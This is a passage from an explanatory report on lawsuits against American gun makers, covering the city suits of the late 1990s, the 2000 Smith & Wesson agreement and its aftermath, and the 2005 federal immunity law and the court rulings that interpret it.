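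| Cincinnati, 1999 | No feasible safety devices; poor warnings | Makers fed an illegal market | Allowed to proceed, 2002; city dropped it, 2003 |
| Gary, 1999 | Negligent design; poor warnings | Makers knew of illegal sales and kept supplying the dealers | Allowed to proceed, 2003; ended under a state law, 2026 |
| NAACP, 1999 | None | Makers and distributors failed to supervise dealers | Dismissed after trial, 2003 |

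Chicago's complaint objected to design features such as easy concealment and resistance to fingerprints, but it did not ask for a missing safety device. A victory for Chicago or the NAACP, a civil rights organization, would mainly have changed the terms on which makers supplied dealers. The claims in New Orleans, Cincinnati and Gary could have changed the guns, but no city's suit reached trial, so no jury decided whether the safety devices were feasible.

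### Cincinnati and Chicago

The Cincinnati and Chicago cases both reached their state supreme courts before either city had to prove its factual allegations. The judges had to assume those allegations were true and decide whether the law offered a remedy.

In 2002, the Ohio Supreme Court voted 4 to 3 to let *City of Cincinnati v. Beretta U.S.A. Corporation* go ahead. It held that a product can be a public nuisance if its design, marketing or sale unreasonably interferes with a public right. The gun makers argued that they did not control a gun when a criminal fired it. The majority replied that the city was accusing them of controlling the creation and supply of an illegal market.

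The court also allowed a claim of negligent design based on missing safety features, although it barred a similar claim under Ohio's product-liability statute because the city had lost only money. It let the city argue that the makers should have warned buyers that a semiautomatic pistol can still hold a cartridge after the magazine is removed. These claims were the part of the city litigation closest to ordinary accident suits over gun design.

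The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected Chicago's suit in *City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2004). Because the law already regulated gun sales heavily, the court required the city to show that the defendants had broken those laws or been negligent. Chicago had not identified a specific violation by any defendant. The court also held that makers and distributors owed the public no duty to keep guns from criminals. It considered the benefit of such a duty speculative because criminals might get guns from other companies. It found the dealers' conduct more troubling but held that the harm came from the later crimes of people they did not control.

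Chicago had some evidence. Twenty of the companies it sued accounted for 48.3 percent of 858,902 guns traced nationwide, though they made up only 2.8 percent of the makers in the database. That comparison is weak, because the complaint did not give their market shares, and large companies will naturally have more guns traced to them. The time between sale and crime was more informative, with a median of 834 days for guns from the distributors Chicago sued and 1,386 days for guns from other distributors. Short intervals can be a sign of trafficking, but they don't show that the distributor knew about it.

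The two rulings differ partly for procedural reasons. Ohio requires only a short statement of the claim, while Illinois requires a plaintiff to set out specific facts. The deeper disagreement was over whether courts could demand more than existing gun laws did. The Ohio judges said that those laws did not cover the distribution practices in the complaint. The Illinois judges thought that regulation was already extensive and that legislators should decide whether to add to it.

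Despite its victory, Cincinnati dropped its suit in 2003 without a trial or a change to any gun. After the Cincinnati ruling and others like it, Ohio's legislature amended its product-liability law in 2005 and 2007, according to Court News Ohio. In a case over opioid sales, the Ohio Supreme Court (2024) barred public nuisance claims based on the sale of products.

### The NAACP trial and the Gary suit

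The NAACP's suit got further than any city's. It sought an order changing how makers and distributors sold handguns, and no damages. An advisory jury cleared 45 defendants and could not agree on 23 others. In *NAACP v. AcuSport* (2003), Weinstein, presiding again, nevertheless found that the industry had contributed to a public nuisance in New York and could have reduced it by supervising dealers more closely.

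He still dismissed the suit, because a private plaintiff in a public nuisance case must have suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public, and he concluded that the NAACP's members had suffered more of the same harm. His finding supports the negligent-marketing theory, but it was one judge's view of evidence that had not persuaded the jury, and it did not change how the defendants did business.

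Gary, Indiana, had unusually direct evidence against dealers. In police stings, one undercover officer told a clerk that he could not legally buy a gun, and a second officer then bought one from the clerk, who knew it was for the first officer. The city said that from 1997 through 2000 police recovered 2,136 handguns used in crimes, and that 764 of them had come through dealers it was suing. In 2003 the state's supreme court allowed the claims of nuisance, negligent sales and negligent design to proceed, but warned that the city might face "major, perhaps insurmountable, obstacles" in proving some of its damages.

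Indiana's legislature tried repeatedly over the next two decades to end the case. It had passed an immunity law in 2001, and in 2015 it made the law retroactive to three days before Gary sued, according to The Indiana Citizen. Courts still let the city continue, and one appeals court ruled that the federal immunity law did not bar the nuisance claim either. In 2024 the legislature reserved such suits to the state, again retroactively. The bill's sponsor, Chris Jeter, told a hearing that it was aimed at "this last pending case", ProPublica reported.

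A trial judge refused to apply the new law to Gary, calling the result a manifest injustice. In December 2025 the Indiana Court of Appeals overruled him. It concluded that the legislature "can legally do exactly what it did", unfair as that might appear, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State appeals court rules lower court must dismiss Gary lawsuit*. On May 21, 2026, the state's supreme court declined to hear the city's appeal, with one justice dissenting, according to its *Indiana Appellate Transfer Action* (2026). The suit had lasted almost 27 years without a trial.

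Kris Brown, president of Brady, the gun-control group that represented Gary, blamed gunmakers' campaign money for what she counted as five laws against the suit (Davies, 2026, *Gary's 27-year lawsuit against gun industry dies with Indiana Supreme Court decision*). The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, called the suit frivolous (The Shooting Wire, 2026, *NSSF Praises Indiana Court Decision to End City of Gary Lawsuit*). No court ever decided whether the makers knew what their dealers were doing.

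### What changed while the suits were pending

Makers began supplying locks with their guns during these years, but the city suits did not start the practice. In October 1997, a year before New Orleans sued, eight large handgun makers promised President Clinton that they would include a child-safety device with each new handgun. *Hamilton* was already under way, but it concerned sales to criminals, which locks would do little to stop. A more likely explanation is that Clinton was also pressing Congress to make such devices compulsory. A separate lock leaves the gun itself unchanged and protects people only if the owner uses it.

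The trade association also began giving away gun locks in 1999, and in 2000 it joined ATF in a campaign called "Don't Lie for the Other Guy", which taught dealers to recognize straw buyers. The *Hamilton* plaintiffs had said that makers should provide this kind of training, and the campaign began a year after the verdict, while dozens of suits were pending. The timing suggests that litigation played some part. But the campaign was voluntary, and it did not commit makers to stop supplying dealers who kept selling to traffickers.

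Better evidence of an effect comes from the cases against dealers. In *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006) studied Chicago, Detroit and Gary, where police ran stings and the cities sued suspected dealers. The researchers counted guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of retail sale, since these may well have come through straw purchases. They then tested whether the counts changed after the stings and compared the results with those in cities that had not used stings.

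The number of these new crime guns fell abruptly in Chicago, by 46.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 30.5 to 58.6 percent), and declined gradually in Detroit. In Gary, there was no significant change beyond that in the comparison cities, even though Gary's lawsuit lasted the longest.

The Chicago result is large, but the lawsuit may not have caused it. The city sued within days of announcing the stings, and Webster (2003) notes that ATF investigated the dealers and several faced prosecution. A dealer who stopped making suspicious sales may have feared prison more than damages. The study measured the supply of new guns to criminals, not gun design. At most, it suggests that pressure on a few identifiable sellers can quickly reduce that supply.

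### The argument over regulation by lawsuit

Most of the cities lost on the ground of remoteness, meaning that too many steps separated the makers' conduct from the cities' losses. Connecticut's highest court dismissed Bridgeport's suit for this reason in 2001. It described a chain that ran from maker to distributor to dealer, then to a straw buyer, the black market and a criminal, and finally to the city's expenses. It added that poverty, drugs, failing schools and unemployment contributed to those expenses, so nobody could say how much the makers owed.

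The Ohio majority replied that police spending and property repairs are easy to calculate and that only the city could sue to recover them. In Boston's case, a Massachusetts judge similarly reasoned that a city pays to police an illegal gun market even if nobody gets shot. These arguments are convincing for the cost of investigating illegal sales, but much less so for lost tax revenue and falling property values, which the cities also wanted to recover and which have many other causes.

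Makers also objected to paying for other people's crimes. After Gary's defeat, Jeter said that if a city can sue an industry whenever someone misuses a lawful product, "there is no limiting principle left". Supporters of the suits answered that they were suing makers for their own carelessness in choosing and supplying dealers. One possible limit, based on the New York court's suggestion in *Hamilton*, is to hold a maker liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a particular seller was selling into the illegal market and kept supplying that seller. Most of the complaints were broader, partly because plaintiffs had little evidence of what each maker knew about each dealer.

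Critics objected most of all to judges making gun policy. An order changing how a national company sells its products can affect buyers in states whose voters never chose the new rule. The Illinois judges wrote, "Litigation should not be used to achieve legislative goals." Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group critical of these suits, warns that a broad enough definition of nuisance would turn almost any product-liability case into a nuisance case and make sellers liable without fault.

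The Indiana judges answered that a court could order a much narrower remedy, such as requiring makers to stop supplying the few dealers near Gary that had unusually high volumes of illegal sales. They also pointed out that states have always used tort law to protect residents from dangerous conduct, even when that conduct begins elsewhere. A FindLaw commentary on the Chicago decision concluded instead that states could limit these suits without help from Congress.

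The objection to regulation through courts is stronger against the sales claims, where the cities put most of their effort, than against the design claims. Federal law licenses gun dealers and requires background checks, and ATF enforces those rules, so a judge who adds sales rules is acting in a field that Congress already regulates. Gun design has no such regulator, though a court may still be a poor place to weigh a feature's costs for every future buyer.

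Finally, gun makers said the cities were using the cost of litigation against them. A company had to defend itself in dozens of courts at once, whatever the merits of each case. John Coale, a lawyer for several of the cities, said publicly that legal fees alone could bankrupt the industry. Supporters could reply that expensive litigation is normal when the alleged harm is large, and that the cities had to pay for it too. Boston's suit survived a motion to dismiss in 2000, but the city dropped it two years later, partly because of the cost.

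Even so, the makers' complaint points to a weakness in these suits as a way to improve guns. Improving its next model does not reduce a maker's defense costs, because the city is suing over guns already sold. Those costs give the maker a reason to settle, but its designs change only if the settlement requires it. Smith & Wesson signed a settlement of that kind in March 2000. Its competitors kept fighting in court and lobbied Congress, which in 2005 passed the law that ended most of the remaining suits.

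## The Smith and Wesson agreement of 2000

On March 17, 2000, Smith & Wesson, one of the two largest American handgun makers, promised the Clinton administration, two states and eleven cities and counties that it would redesign its guns and supervise its dealers. In return, the governments promised to drop their suits against the company or not to file any. No other gunmaker signed such a schedule of design changes. Customers boycotted the company, its British owner sold it 14 months later, and the governments never enforced the agreement. But the company built one feature from the schedule into nearly every revolver it made for more than 20 years.

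### Secret talks at airports

Tomkins, a British conglomerate, had owned Smith & Wesson since 1987 and wanted to sell it, but the cities' lawsuits were deterring buyers. The chief executive, Ed Shultz, had come from furniture manufacturing and treated the lawsuits as a business problem.

New York's attorney general opened talks with several gun makers in July 1999, but made little progress once the industry's trade association joined. In December Andrew Cuomo, the secretary of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), announced that his department was considering a class action on behalf of the country's 3,191 public housing authorities. President Clinton told reporters that the aim was to change how makers marketed guns, not to collect money. HUD (2000) estimated that the 100 largest authorities alone had 10,000 gun crimes a year. In such a suit, the makers would have faced a national plaintiff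 with far more money than any city.

According to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, one of Cuomo's lawyers then telephoned five gunmakers, and only Shultz agreed to talk. The account is critical of the industry and relies heavily on Cuomo's memoir. Shultz insisted on secrecy, so the two sides met at airports around the country. In February he brought in Paul Jannuzzo, general counsel of the pistol maker Glock. Jannuzzo did not share Shultz's belief that engineers could build a gun that recognized its owner, and Glock left the talks in early March.

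O'Connell and Barrett (2002) give a different date and reason in their *Wall Street Journal* report, *Smith & Wesson Retools Image as Lawsuits Falter*. They write that Glock broke off after March 17, largely to avoid the public anger at Smith & Wesson. Both accounts may be partly right, since a Glock manager said just after the announcement that the company was reviewing the terms, and Jannuzzo rejected them within days.

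### The design terms

The agreement required existing models to comply within 60 days unless a term set a longer deadline, according to the full text posted by the gun lobby group NRA-ILA as *Settlement Document*. ATF or an agreed laboratory would test each model. The right-hand column below combines two accounts of the company's existing practice, both written by critics of the deal.

| Design term | Deadline | Existing practice, according to critics |
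|---|---|---|
| A separate lock with every gun | 60 days | The company had supplied locks since 1997 |
| No firing after one-meter drops onto steel, from several angles | 60 days | Its handguns already passed drop tests |
| A child under six cannot readily fire the gun | 12 months | Heavy triggers on revolvers and the need to pull back a pistol's slide already met this |
| A loaded-chamber indicator, or a way to see the round, on pistols | 12 months | Not addressed |
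| A magazine disconnect on pistols for buyers who want one | 12 months | Not addressed |
| A built-in lock that opens with a key, combination or similar device | 24 months | New |
| User authentication in all new designs | 36 months | Research only |

Smith & Wesson also agreed to spend 2 percent of its annual firearms revenue on authentication. It could leave existing designs unchanged unless the eight companies with the largest gun sales in the United States all agreed to put authentication in every gun, in which case it would do the same. This clause spared Smith & Wesson from risking its sales by going first. Under a similar clause, it had to match any stricter reforms that other makers accepted, once the companies involved accounted for half of American handgun sales.

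The company also promised not to sell guns that an owner could turn into automatic weapons "with few additional parts and/or minimal modifications". Cities later made much the same complaint about Glock's pistols. The clause's wording covers legal guns that are easy to convert, not only guns that are already automatic, though the gun-rights writer David Kopel dismissed it as a repetition of a 1934 law. The agreement's drop test specified a height and a surface, but the conversion clause had no test, so a dispute over a particular pistol would have gone to the agreement's overseers or a judge.

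A five-member commission was to oversee the agreement. The cities and counties would choose two members, and the states, ATF and the makers would choose one each. The agreement was to be enforceable as a contract and as a court order.

### How much of it was new

Critics on both sides of the gun debate said the deal changed little. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, pointed out in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) that the company already supplied locks, met the size and quality standards and was working on authentication. Kopel (2000) went through the terms one by one in *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* and reached a similar view. A company spokesman said the deal "doesn't change a lot of things" about how the company did business but would save a lot in legal costs.

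All three had reasons to downplay the deal. The Center wanted legislation and thought industry promises were worthless. Kopel argued that Smith & Wesson had accepted terms that were cheap for itself and ruinous for smaller rivals. The company was trying to calm its customers. But they agree on the specifics, and the NRA's *Beretta Statement On The S&W Agreement* (2000), an article by a competitor's general counsel, confirms that nearly every handgun maker was already shipping locks.

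The built-in lock, the authentication deadline and the 2 percent pledge were real changes. The company had total net sales of $112.0 million in the year to April 2000, so the pledge could have cost it up to $2.2 million a year, more than the $1.6 million it spent on all research and development. A court order requiring existing practices also had some value, provided somebody enforced it, because a company can quietly drop a voluntary feature.

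In April 2000 Smith and Wesson posted a "clarification" of the agreement on its website. The agreement barred dealers from gun shows unless every seller there ran background checks, but the company now said this applied only to its own products and not to private sales. The Violence Policy Center gave three examples of such backtracking, all of which concerned dealers, not gun design. *Is gun maker's deal with U.S. off target?* (Weisman, 2000) reports that federal officials called the clarification a public relations move and said they were willing to go to court.

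### The boycott and the sales figures

The National Rifle Association (NRA) called the deal "craven self-interest" and gave its supporters the company's phone and fax numbers and Shultz's email address. Gun owners' websites called for a boycott. Reason (2000) reported that Joseph Olson, a law professor, urged buyers to avoid the company through 2001 so that it would not survive to carry out the deal.

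Dealers objected mainly to the sales terms. They would have to restrict purchases of several handguns by one buyer, open their records to the commission and stop selling certain legal products made by other companies. Bill Carter, who owned five large stores around Houston, told the trade writer Robert Hausman that the agreement would force dealers to drop the brand. RSR Group, the company's biggest customer, said Smith & Wesson had "agreed to something we can't adhere to". The design terms alone might have provoked less opposition, though many gun owners also resented any deal with Clinton.

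Estimates of the damage vary. O'Connell and Barrett cite industry officials who estimated that retail sales of the company's guns had fallen by 40 to 60 percent by the fall of 2000. The best source is the audited accounts that the company's buyer, Saf-T-Hammer (2001), filed with securities regulators. The first year in the table includes six weeks of the boycott, so the comparison slightly understates the decline.

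| | Year to April 29, 2000 | Year to April 28, 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $112.0 million | $70.7 million | −37% |
| Sales abroad | $16.4 million | $15.1 million | −8% |
| Sales in the United States | $95.5 million | $55.6 million | −42% |
| Gross profit | $30.8 million | $7.5 million | −76% |
| Net loss | $0.2 million | $57.6 million | |

The *Journal* reported a second-year loss of $14 million, but the audited loss was four times as large. Half of it was a $29 million write-down of goodwill, the amount Tomkins had paid for the company above the value of its assets. The write-down used no cash, so the fall in gross profit is a better measure of the harm.

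### Boycott, market and debt

Gun sales were falling across the industry. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*, from May 2001, quotes the owner of a large Georgia gun shop whose sales had dropped about 20 percent in a year, and suggests that falling crime had reduced demand. American handgun production had already fallen 52 percent between 1993 and 1999, before the boycott, though much of that decline occurred because makers of cheap pistols closed.

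The boycott was probably the largest single cause of Smith & Wesson's 42 percent decline in domestic sales. The market would explain about half of that decline if every American dealer had done as badly as the one in Georgia. The company's foreign sales, which American politics and crime affected little, barely changed. According to its accounts, its largest customer's share of sales fell from 17 to 11 percent. If that customer was RSR in both years, its purchases dropped from about $19 million to $8 million, which is more than a quarter of the total decline.

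Debt weakened Smith & Wesson before its customers left, though it did not drive them away. In 1997 Tomkins had the company declare it a dividend of $73.8 million and pay with a note bearing 9 percent interest. The interest came to $6.7 million a year, almost twice the company's operating profit in the year to April 2000. But Tomkins also held the company's spare cash and paid interest on it, which reduced the net cost to under $3 million a year.

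On May 11, 2001, Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a tiny Arizona maker of gun locks. Tomkins had paid an estimated $112 million for the company in 1987. The two prices are hard to compare because Saf-T-Hammer also guaranteed a $30 million note that Smith & Wesson still owed Tomkins, and it acquired about $28.6 million in cash with the business. Tomkins had wanted to sell before the agreement, but the boycott seems to have lowered the price and scared off rival bidders.

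Sales recovered slowly and were $76.5 million in the year to April 2002, according to Smith & Wesson's annual report, *Form 10-KSB* (2002). The company attributed the recovery to its return to American ownership, a friendlier administration and a weaker backlash, as well as the surge in gun buying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when its output rose from about 10,600 handguns a month to 13,400. In the year to April 2005 Smith & Wesson sold $113.6 million of handguns, more than its total sales in the year before the boycott.

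### Nobody enforced the agreement

Smith & Wesson received almost none of the relief from lawsuits it had negotiated. As the backlash grew, the company began to argue over the agreement's details with gun-control lawyers, who persuaded the cities to hold off on dismissing their suits. Nine of the eleven cities and counties that signed had suits pending, and by July 2002 none of them had dismissed the company under the agreement. Boston, which was not among the eleven, signed a separate settlement that a court approved, but the two sides cancelled it in 2002, when Boston dropped its suit.

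The new George W. Bush administration did not act on the federal agreement. HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* reports that a HUD official told the *Journal* in 2001, "HUD is not enforcing it." A former aide to Cuomo who had worked on the deal told HuffPost that a Gore administration would have enforced it aggressively. He had reason to defend the deal, but federal officials had already talked of going to court in April 2000, when Clinton was still in office.

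Smith & Wesson argued in its 2002 annual report that the agreement did not bind it because it had received nothing in return. It conceded, however, that it "remains technically bound" and warned that enforcement could hurt its sales. HUD had given the company only informal assurances, and some gun owners refused to buy its products until the government cancelled the agreement in writing.

Most of the design terms lapsed more because of the change of government than because of the boycott. The boycott gave Smith & Wesson a strong reason to escape its commitments, but falling sales would not have freed it from a court order. It could abandon the terms only because neither the cities nor the federal government held it to its promises.

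Without enforcement, the company did not meet the agreement's authentication terms. In the year to April 2002 it spent about $1.9 million on research into new products, but a federal research agency reimbursed $1.3 million of that for work on an electronic gun. The company therefore spent about $0.6 million of its own money on all research, while 2 percent of that year's firearms sales would have been about $1.2 million. The 36-month deadline passed in March 2003 with authentication still confined to prototypes, and the company has continued to introduce guns that anyone can fire.

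### The lock that outlived the deal

By late 2001, a few months ahead of the agreement's deadline, Smith & Wesson was shipping revolvers with a built-in lock. Turning a key in a keyhole above the button that releases the cylinder blocks the hammer. The owner can leave the lock open permanently, as Kopel had noted.

*Unlocking The Future* (2025), in the NRA's magazine *American Rifleman*, finds it curious that the new owners installed the lock when the government was not asking for it. One possible reason is that Saf-T-Hammer made gun locks, and its annual report mentioned that some jurisdictions might come to require such devices. It had also taken over only about six months earlier, which is a short time to redesign a line of revolver frames, so the work had probably begun under Tomkins with the March 2002 deadline in mind. No internal document settles the matter. The agreement most likely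 explains why the lock existed, while the new owners' business better explains why they kept it after the threat had gone.

Customers kept complaining about the lock because it changed the shape of the frame and, according to rumor, could fail and jam the gun. Some longtime buyers refused to buy the revolvers. Yet for more than 20 years nearly every Smith & Wesson revolver had the lock, except for a few models with hidden hammers, according to Chris Baker of the ammunition retailer Lucky Gunner.

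In 2024 the distributor Lipsey's asked Smith & Wesson for small revolvers without the lock, and they sold very well. The company's president agreed to phase the lock out, and 13 of the 14 new revolver models released by the middle of 2025 lacked it. The Firearm Blog's *Wheelgun Wednesday* reports that the change took time because engineers had designed the frames around the lock and had to rework them. The cost of that work may also help explain why the lock lasted so long after nobody required it.

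On the new revolvers, a plate and a small spring fill the space where the lock used to be. They act as a second drop safety, in case a change to the gun's springs disables the first. Some states, including California, test handguns by dropping them. The company has replaced a lock meant to prevent unauthorized use, which many customers hated, with parts that help prevent accidental firing and that customers are unlikely to notice.

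### Why the other makers waited

Shultz had agreed to the deal to save money, but the company's gross profit fell by $23 million in the year after he signed. According to Kopel, the company claimed that legal fees would have closed it within a year. O'Connell and Barrett put its litigation costs at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, though a single large verdict could have cost far more. Shultz left in the fall of 2000, and said in 2021 that he did not regret agreeing to the reforms.

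Cuomo and his allies tried to make other gun companies sign a separate "Code of Conduct" by threatening to withhold police orders. Beretta refused. Its general counsel, Jeff Reh, objected that politicians suing the industry would control the commission, and that any city signing the code could later sue to enforce it. He also said the code could require makers to fit new safety devices to every handgun they had already sold. Smith & Wesson's agreement did not require this.

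Makers could also hope for a better outcome. By 2000 thirteen states had barred city suits against the industry, including Texas, where Bush was governor. In his memoir, Cuomo paraphrases the makers' position as a decision to wait for a Bush victory and legal immunity. A HUD statement from 2000 also cites news reports that gunmakers would wait for the November election for this reason.

Waiting was rational for gun makers because a company that signed risked losing customers in return for a promise the cities might not keep, and the alternative was a few more years of legal fees. By 2002, about 28 states had barred the suits, and the makers were asking Congress to bar them nationwide.

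## The federal immunity law of 2005

President George W. Bush signed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act on October 26, 2005, after the Senate passed it by 65 votes to 31 and the House by 283 to 144. It barred most new suits over gun crimes and required courts to immediately dismiss any such suit already pending (*Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, 2005). Congress still allowed suits over defective guns, but with a limit that often protects makers when someone pulls the trigger of a pistol believing it is empty.

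### What the law bars and allows

The law bars civil suits and administrative proceedings against gun makers, sellers and trade associations over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition. It covers suits by governments as well as victims, and requests for court orders as well as damages. According to Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers from the legal arm of a gun-control group, judges usually ask first whether the suit is over criminal or unlawful misuse and, if it is, whether one of six exceptions allows it. Someone hurt by a gun that fired when its owner dropped it can usually sue without an exception, because nobody misused the gun.

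| Exception | Suits it allows | Bearing on gun design |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted supplier | A victim sues a person with a conviction for supplying a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug crime | None |
| Careless or unlawful sale | A victim sues a seller who gave a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or whose breach of a safety law counts as negligence | None |
| Predicate exception | A plaintiff sues a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation caused the harm | Only if such a law covers design |
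| Contract and warranty | A buyer claims that the gun was not what the seller promised | Indirect |
| Defect | A plaintiff sues over death, injury or property damage from a defect, unless a criminal act fired the gun | Direct |
| Federal enforcement | The US attorney general enforces federal gun laws | None |

The exceptions create no right to sue, so a plaintiff whose case falls under one still has to win under ordinary state law. In a defect case, this means proving that the design was defective.

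Plaintiffs have won substantial sums from sellers. In January 2026 a federal jury in Maryland ordered Walmart to pay $10.5 million after a store sold a gun to an employee who showed obvious signs of mental illness and intoxication. A Missouri gun shop paid $2.2 million to settle a suit by a widow whose severely mentally ill daughter had killed her own father. The widow had begged the shop not to sell her daughter a gun. These cases give dealers a reason to refuse dangerous buyers, but they don't pressure manufacturers to change how they design guns.

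The federal rule that dealers must supply a storage or safety device with each handgun also comes from this act.

### When a trigger pull is the only cause

The defect exception covers people who use a gun as its maker intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. But if "a volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire, the court must treat that act as the sole proximate cause of the harm. The maker is then not liable, even if a different design would have prevented the shooting.

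Ordinary tort law lets a jury divide the blame for an injury, and the jury in Brandon Maxfield's case assigned Bryco 10 percent. Under the 2005 law, Bryco's share on his design claim would be zero if the man who fired the pistol committed a crime by pulling the trigger.

*Adames v. Sheahan* (2009) applied this rule. A 13-year-old boy took the magazine out of his father's Beretta pistol and, thinking the gun was empty, pointed it at a friend and pulled the trigger. The round still in the chamber killed the friend. A juvenile court found that the boy had committed involuntary manslaughter, and the victim's family sued Beretta over the pistol's design and warnings. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the boy's act was volitional because he had chosen to point the gun and pull the trigger, even though he never meant to shoot anyone.

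*Travieso v. Glock* (2021), a federal case in Arizona, went further. A 14-year-old girl made the same mistake, and her shot injured the plaintiff. Although nobody charged her, the judge decided that her conduct amounted to crimes such as reckless endangerment and dismissed the claim against Glock.

*Gustafson v. Springfield* began with another such shooting in Pennsylvania in March 2016. A 14-year-old saw that a pistol's magazine was out, pulled the trigger and killed his friend J.R. Gustafson, who was 13. J.R.'s parents sued the maker, Springfield Armory, and the store that sold the gun. According to Product Law Perspective (2025), their main design claim was that the pistol lacked a magazine disconnect. The trial court dismissed the suit in 2019.

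In 2020 three appeals judges held that the immunity law covered the suit but was unconstitutional. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling. In 2022 the parents won by five votes to four, even though seven of the nine judges thought the law covered the suit and five thought it was constitutional. Of the five judges who sided with the parents, three thought the law was unconstitutional, one thought it did not cover the suit, and one thought both.

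The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ended the suit on March 31, 2025. Justice Mundy (2025), in *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc.*, rejected the parents' argument that the law covers only harm "solely caused" by misuse. That phrase appears in the law's statement of purposes, but its ban on lawsuits applies to harm "resulting from" misuse, which is broader. The court found that the juvenile case had proved involuntary manslaughter beyond a reasonable doubt, so the boy's act counted as the sole cause. It also upheld the law as a valid use of Congress's power. Springfield's trade association, the NSSF (2025), called the suit frivolous and noted that the ruling was unanimous.

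The parents then asked the US Supreme Court whether Congress can require judges to dismiss claims based on a state's common law (the rules courts make) while allowing claims based on its statutes. Springfield and the federal government filed their responses in November 2025, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch* (2025).

Other courts have disagreed about which crimes count. Everytown Law's *Product Defect Exception*, a chapter of the same guide, collects the cases.

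| Case | What happened | How the court treated the alleged crime | Defect claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chavez v. Glock* (California, 2012) | A police officer's three-year-old son fired his pistol in a vehicle | The father's careless storage was too remote from the shot | Not barred |
| *Ryan v. Hughes-Ortiz* (Massachusetts, 2012) | A man with a felony conviction died handling a stolen pistol | His illegal possession caused the shot | Barred |
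| *Heikkila v. Kahr* (federal court in Colorado, 2022) | A man's pistol went off in a movie theater | Carrying it against the rules did not cause the shot | Not barred |
| *Johnson v. Bass Pro* (Kansas, 2025) | A man pulled the trigger while taking a pistol apart in a car | Firing on a public road was a crime even without intent | Barred |

Everytown Law criticizes the Massachusetts ruling because the court never explained how being a felon caused the gun to fire. It also cites the law's lead sponsor, Senator Larry Craig, who told the Senate in 2005 that a technical violation of a possession law would not bar a suit. The Kansas ruling may matter more in practice, because it allows a crime that requires no guilty intent to bar a defect claim.

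Courts that follow *Adames* and *Gustafson* will usually dismiss a claim over a missing magazine disconnect or loaded-chamber indicator if a teenager pointed the gun at a friend, but they may allow the claim if the shooter was three years old. The same part could prevent both shootings. According to CDC figures, shooters who think the gun is unloaded cause about a hundred deaths a year and many more injuries. Some of those shooters committed no crime, so the rule blocks claims over only some of these shootings.

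The case for the rule is that pointing a gun at someone and pulling the trigger is a serious wrong whatever the shooter believes. *Victories & Challenges As The Protection Of Lawful Commerce In Arms Act*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, denies that a missing magazine disconnect is a defect. It also urges gun owners to be suspicious of product-liability suits brought by groups that use the courts to pursue gun control. Design-defect claims face obstacles beyond the immunity law. Blocher and Buccafusco, who criticize the law, concede that courts generally do not accept a missing safety feature as a design defect.

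### Suing a maker for breaking a law

The predicate exception is the main way to sue a maker over an intentional shooting. The plaintiff must show that the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and that the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. A clear example is selling to a straw buyer who the seller knows is lying. The main dispute has been whether a general law that does not mention guns can qualify.

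New York City sued gunmakers in 2000 over their supply of guns to the illegal market. After the 2005 law passed, the city argued that its suit could continue because the gunmakers had broken the state's criminal nuisance law. In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), a federal appeals court disagreed and ordered the case dismissed. It held that a qualifying statute must either regulate guns expressly, have been applied to gun sales in the past, or clearly concern the buying and selling of guns.

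In 1999 a gunman wounded five people at a Jewish community center in Los Angeles and then killed a mail carrier, Joseph Ileto, with a Glock pistol that had once belonged to a police department. The plaintiffs in *Ileto v. Glock* blamed Glock's distribution practices and sued under California's general tort statutes. In 2009 another federal appeals court dismissed the claims against Glock, ruling that Congress had meant to bar suits based on general tort rules, even those a state had written into its code. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

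The plaintiffs in *Soto v. Bushmaster* succeeded by using a consumer-protection law. In 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle made by Remington. The families argued that Remington's advertising promoted the rifle for assaults on other people, in violation of the state's ban on unfair trade practices. One advertisement told buyers to consider their "man card" reissued. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court voted four to three to let the advertising claim proceed, but rejected the argument that selling such rifles to civilians was itself wrongful. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the families settled in 2022 for $73 million.

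The Supreme Court first interpreted the exception in a suit by Mexico, which sought $10 billion over guns trafficked to its drug cartels. Mexico argued that American gun makers had helped dealers break federal gun laws by continuing to supply them, which would itself be a violation. A federal appeals court allowed the suit in 2024, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it on June 5, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) analyzes the ruling. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that helping a crime requires taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. Mexico had accused the makers of indifference to illegal sales by dealers it mostly did not identify, which the Court found insufficient.

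Mexico also complained about design, objecting to military-style rifles and to serial numbers that criminals could easily remove. Kagan answered that many ordinary buyers want such rifles, and that federal law does not require makers to use tamper-resistant serial numbers. Failing to make a gun safer than the law requires was therefore not evidence that a maker had joined in a crime.

After this ruling, a plaintiff who relies on federal law needs evidence about particular sales. Victims rarely have it, because makers do not usually know who bought a given gun from a dealer. State laws have therefore become more important to plaintiffs.

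### State laws written to fit the exception

The immunity law allows suits over violations of gun statutes, so a state can permit more suits by passing its own statute, as New York did in 2021. Blocher and Buccafusco report that New York's law requires gun companies to adopt "reasonable controls and procedures" against unlawful possession, use, marketing and sale of their products in the state. It also forbids them to endanger public safety knowingly or recklessly through unreasonable conduct. Victims and governments can sue over violations.

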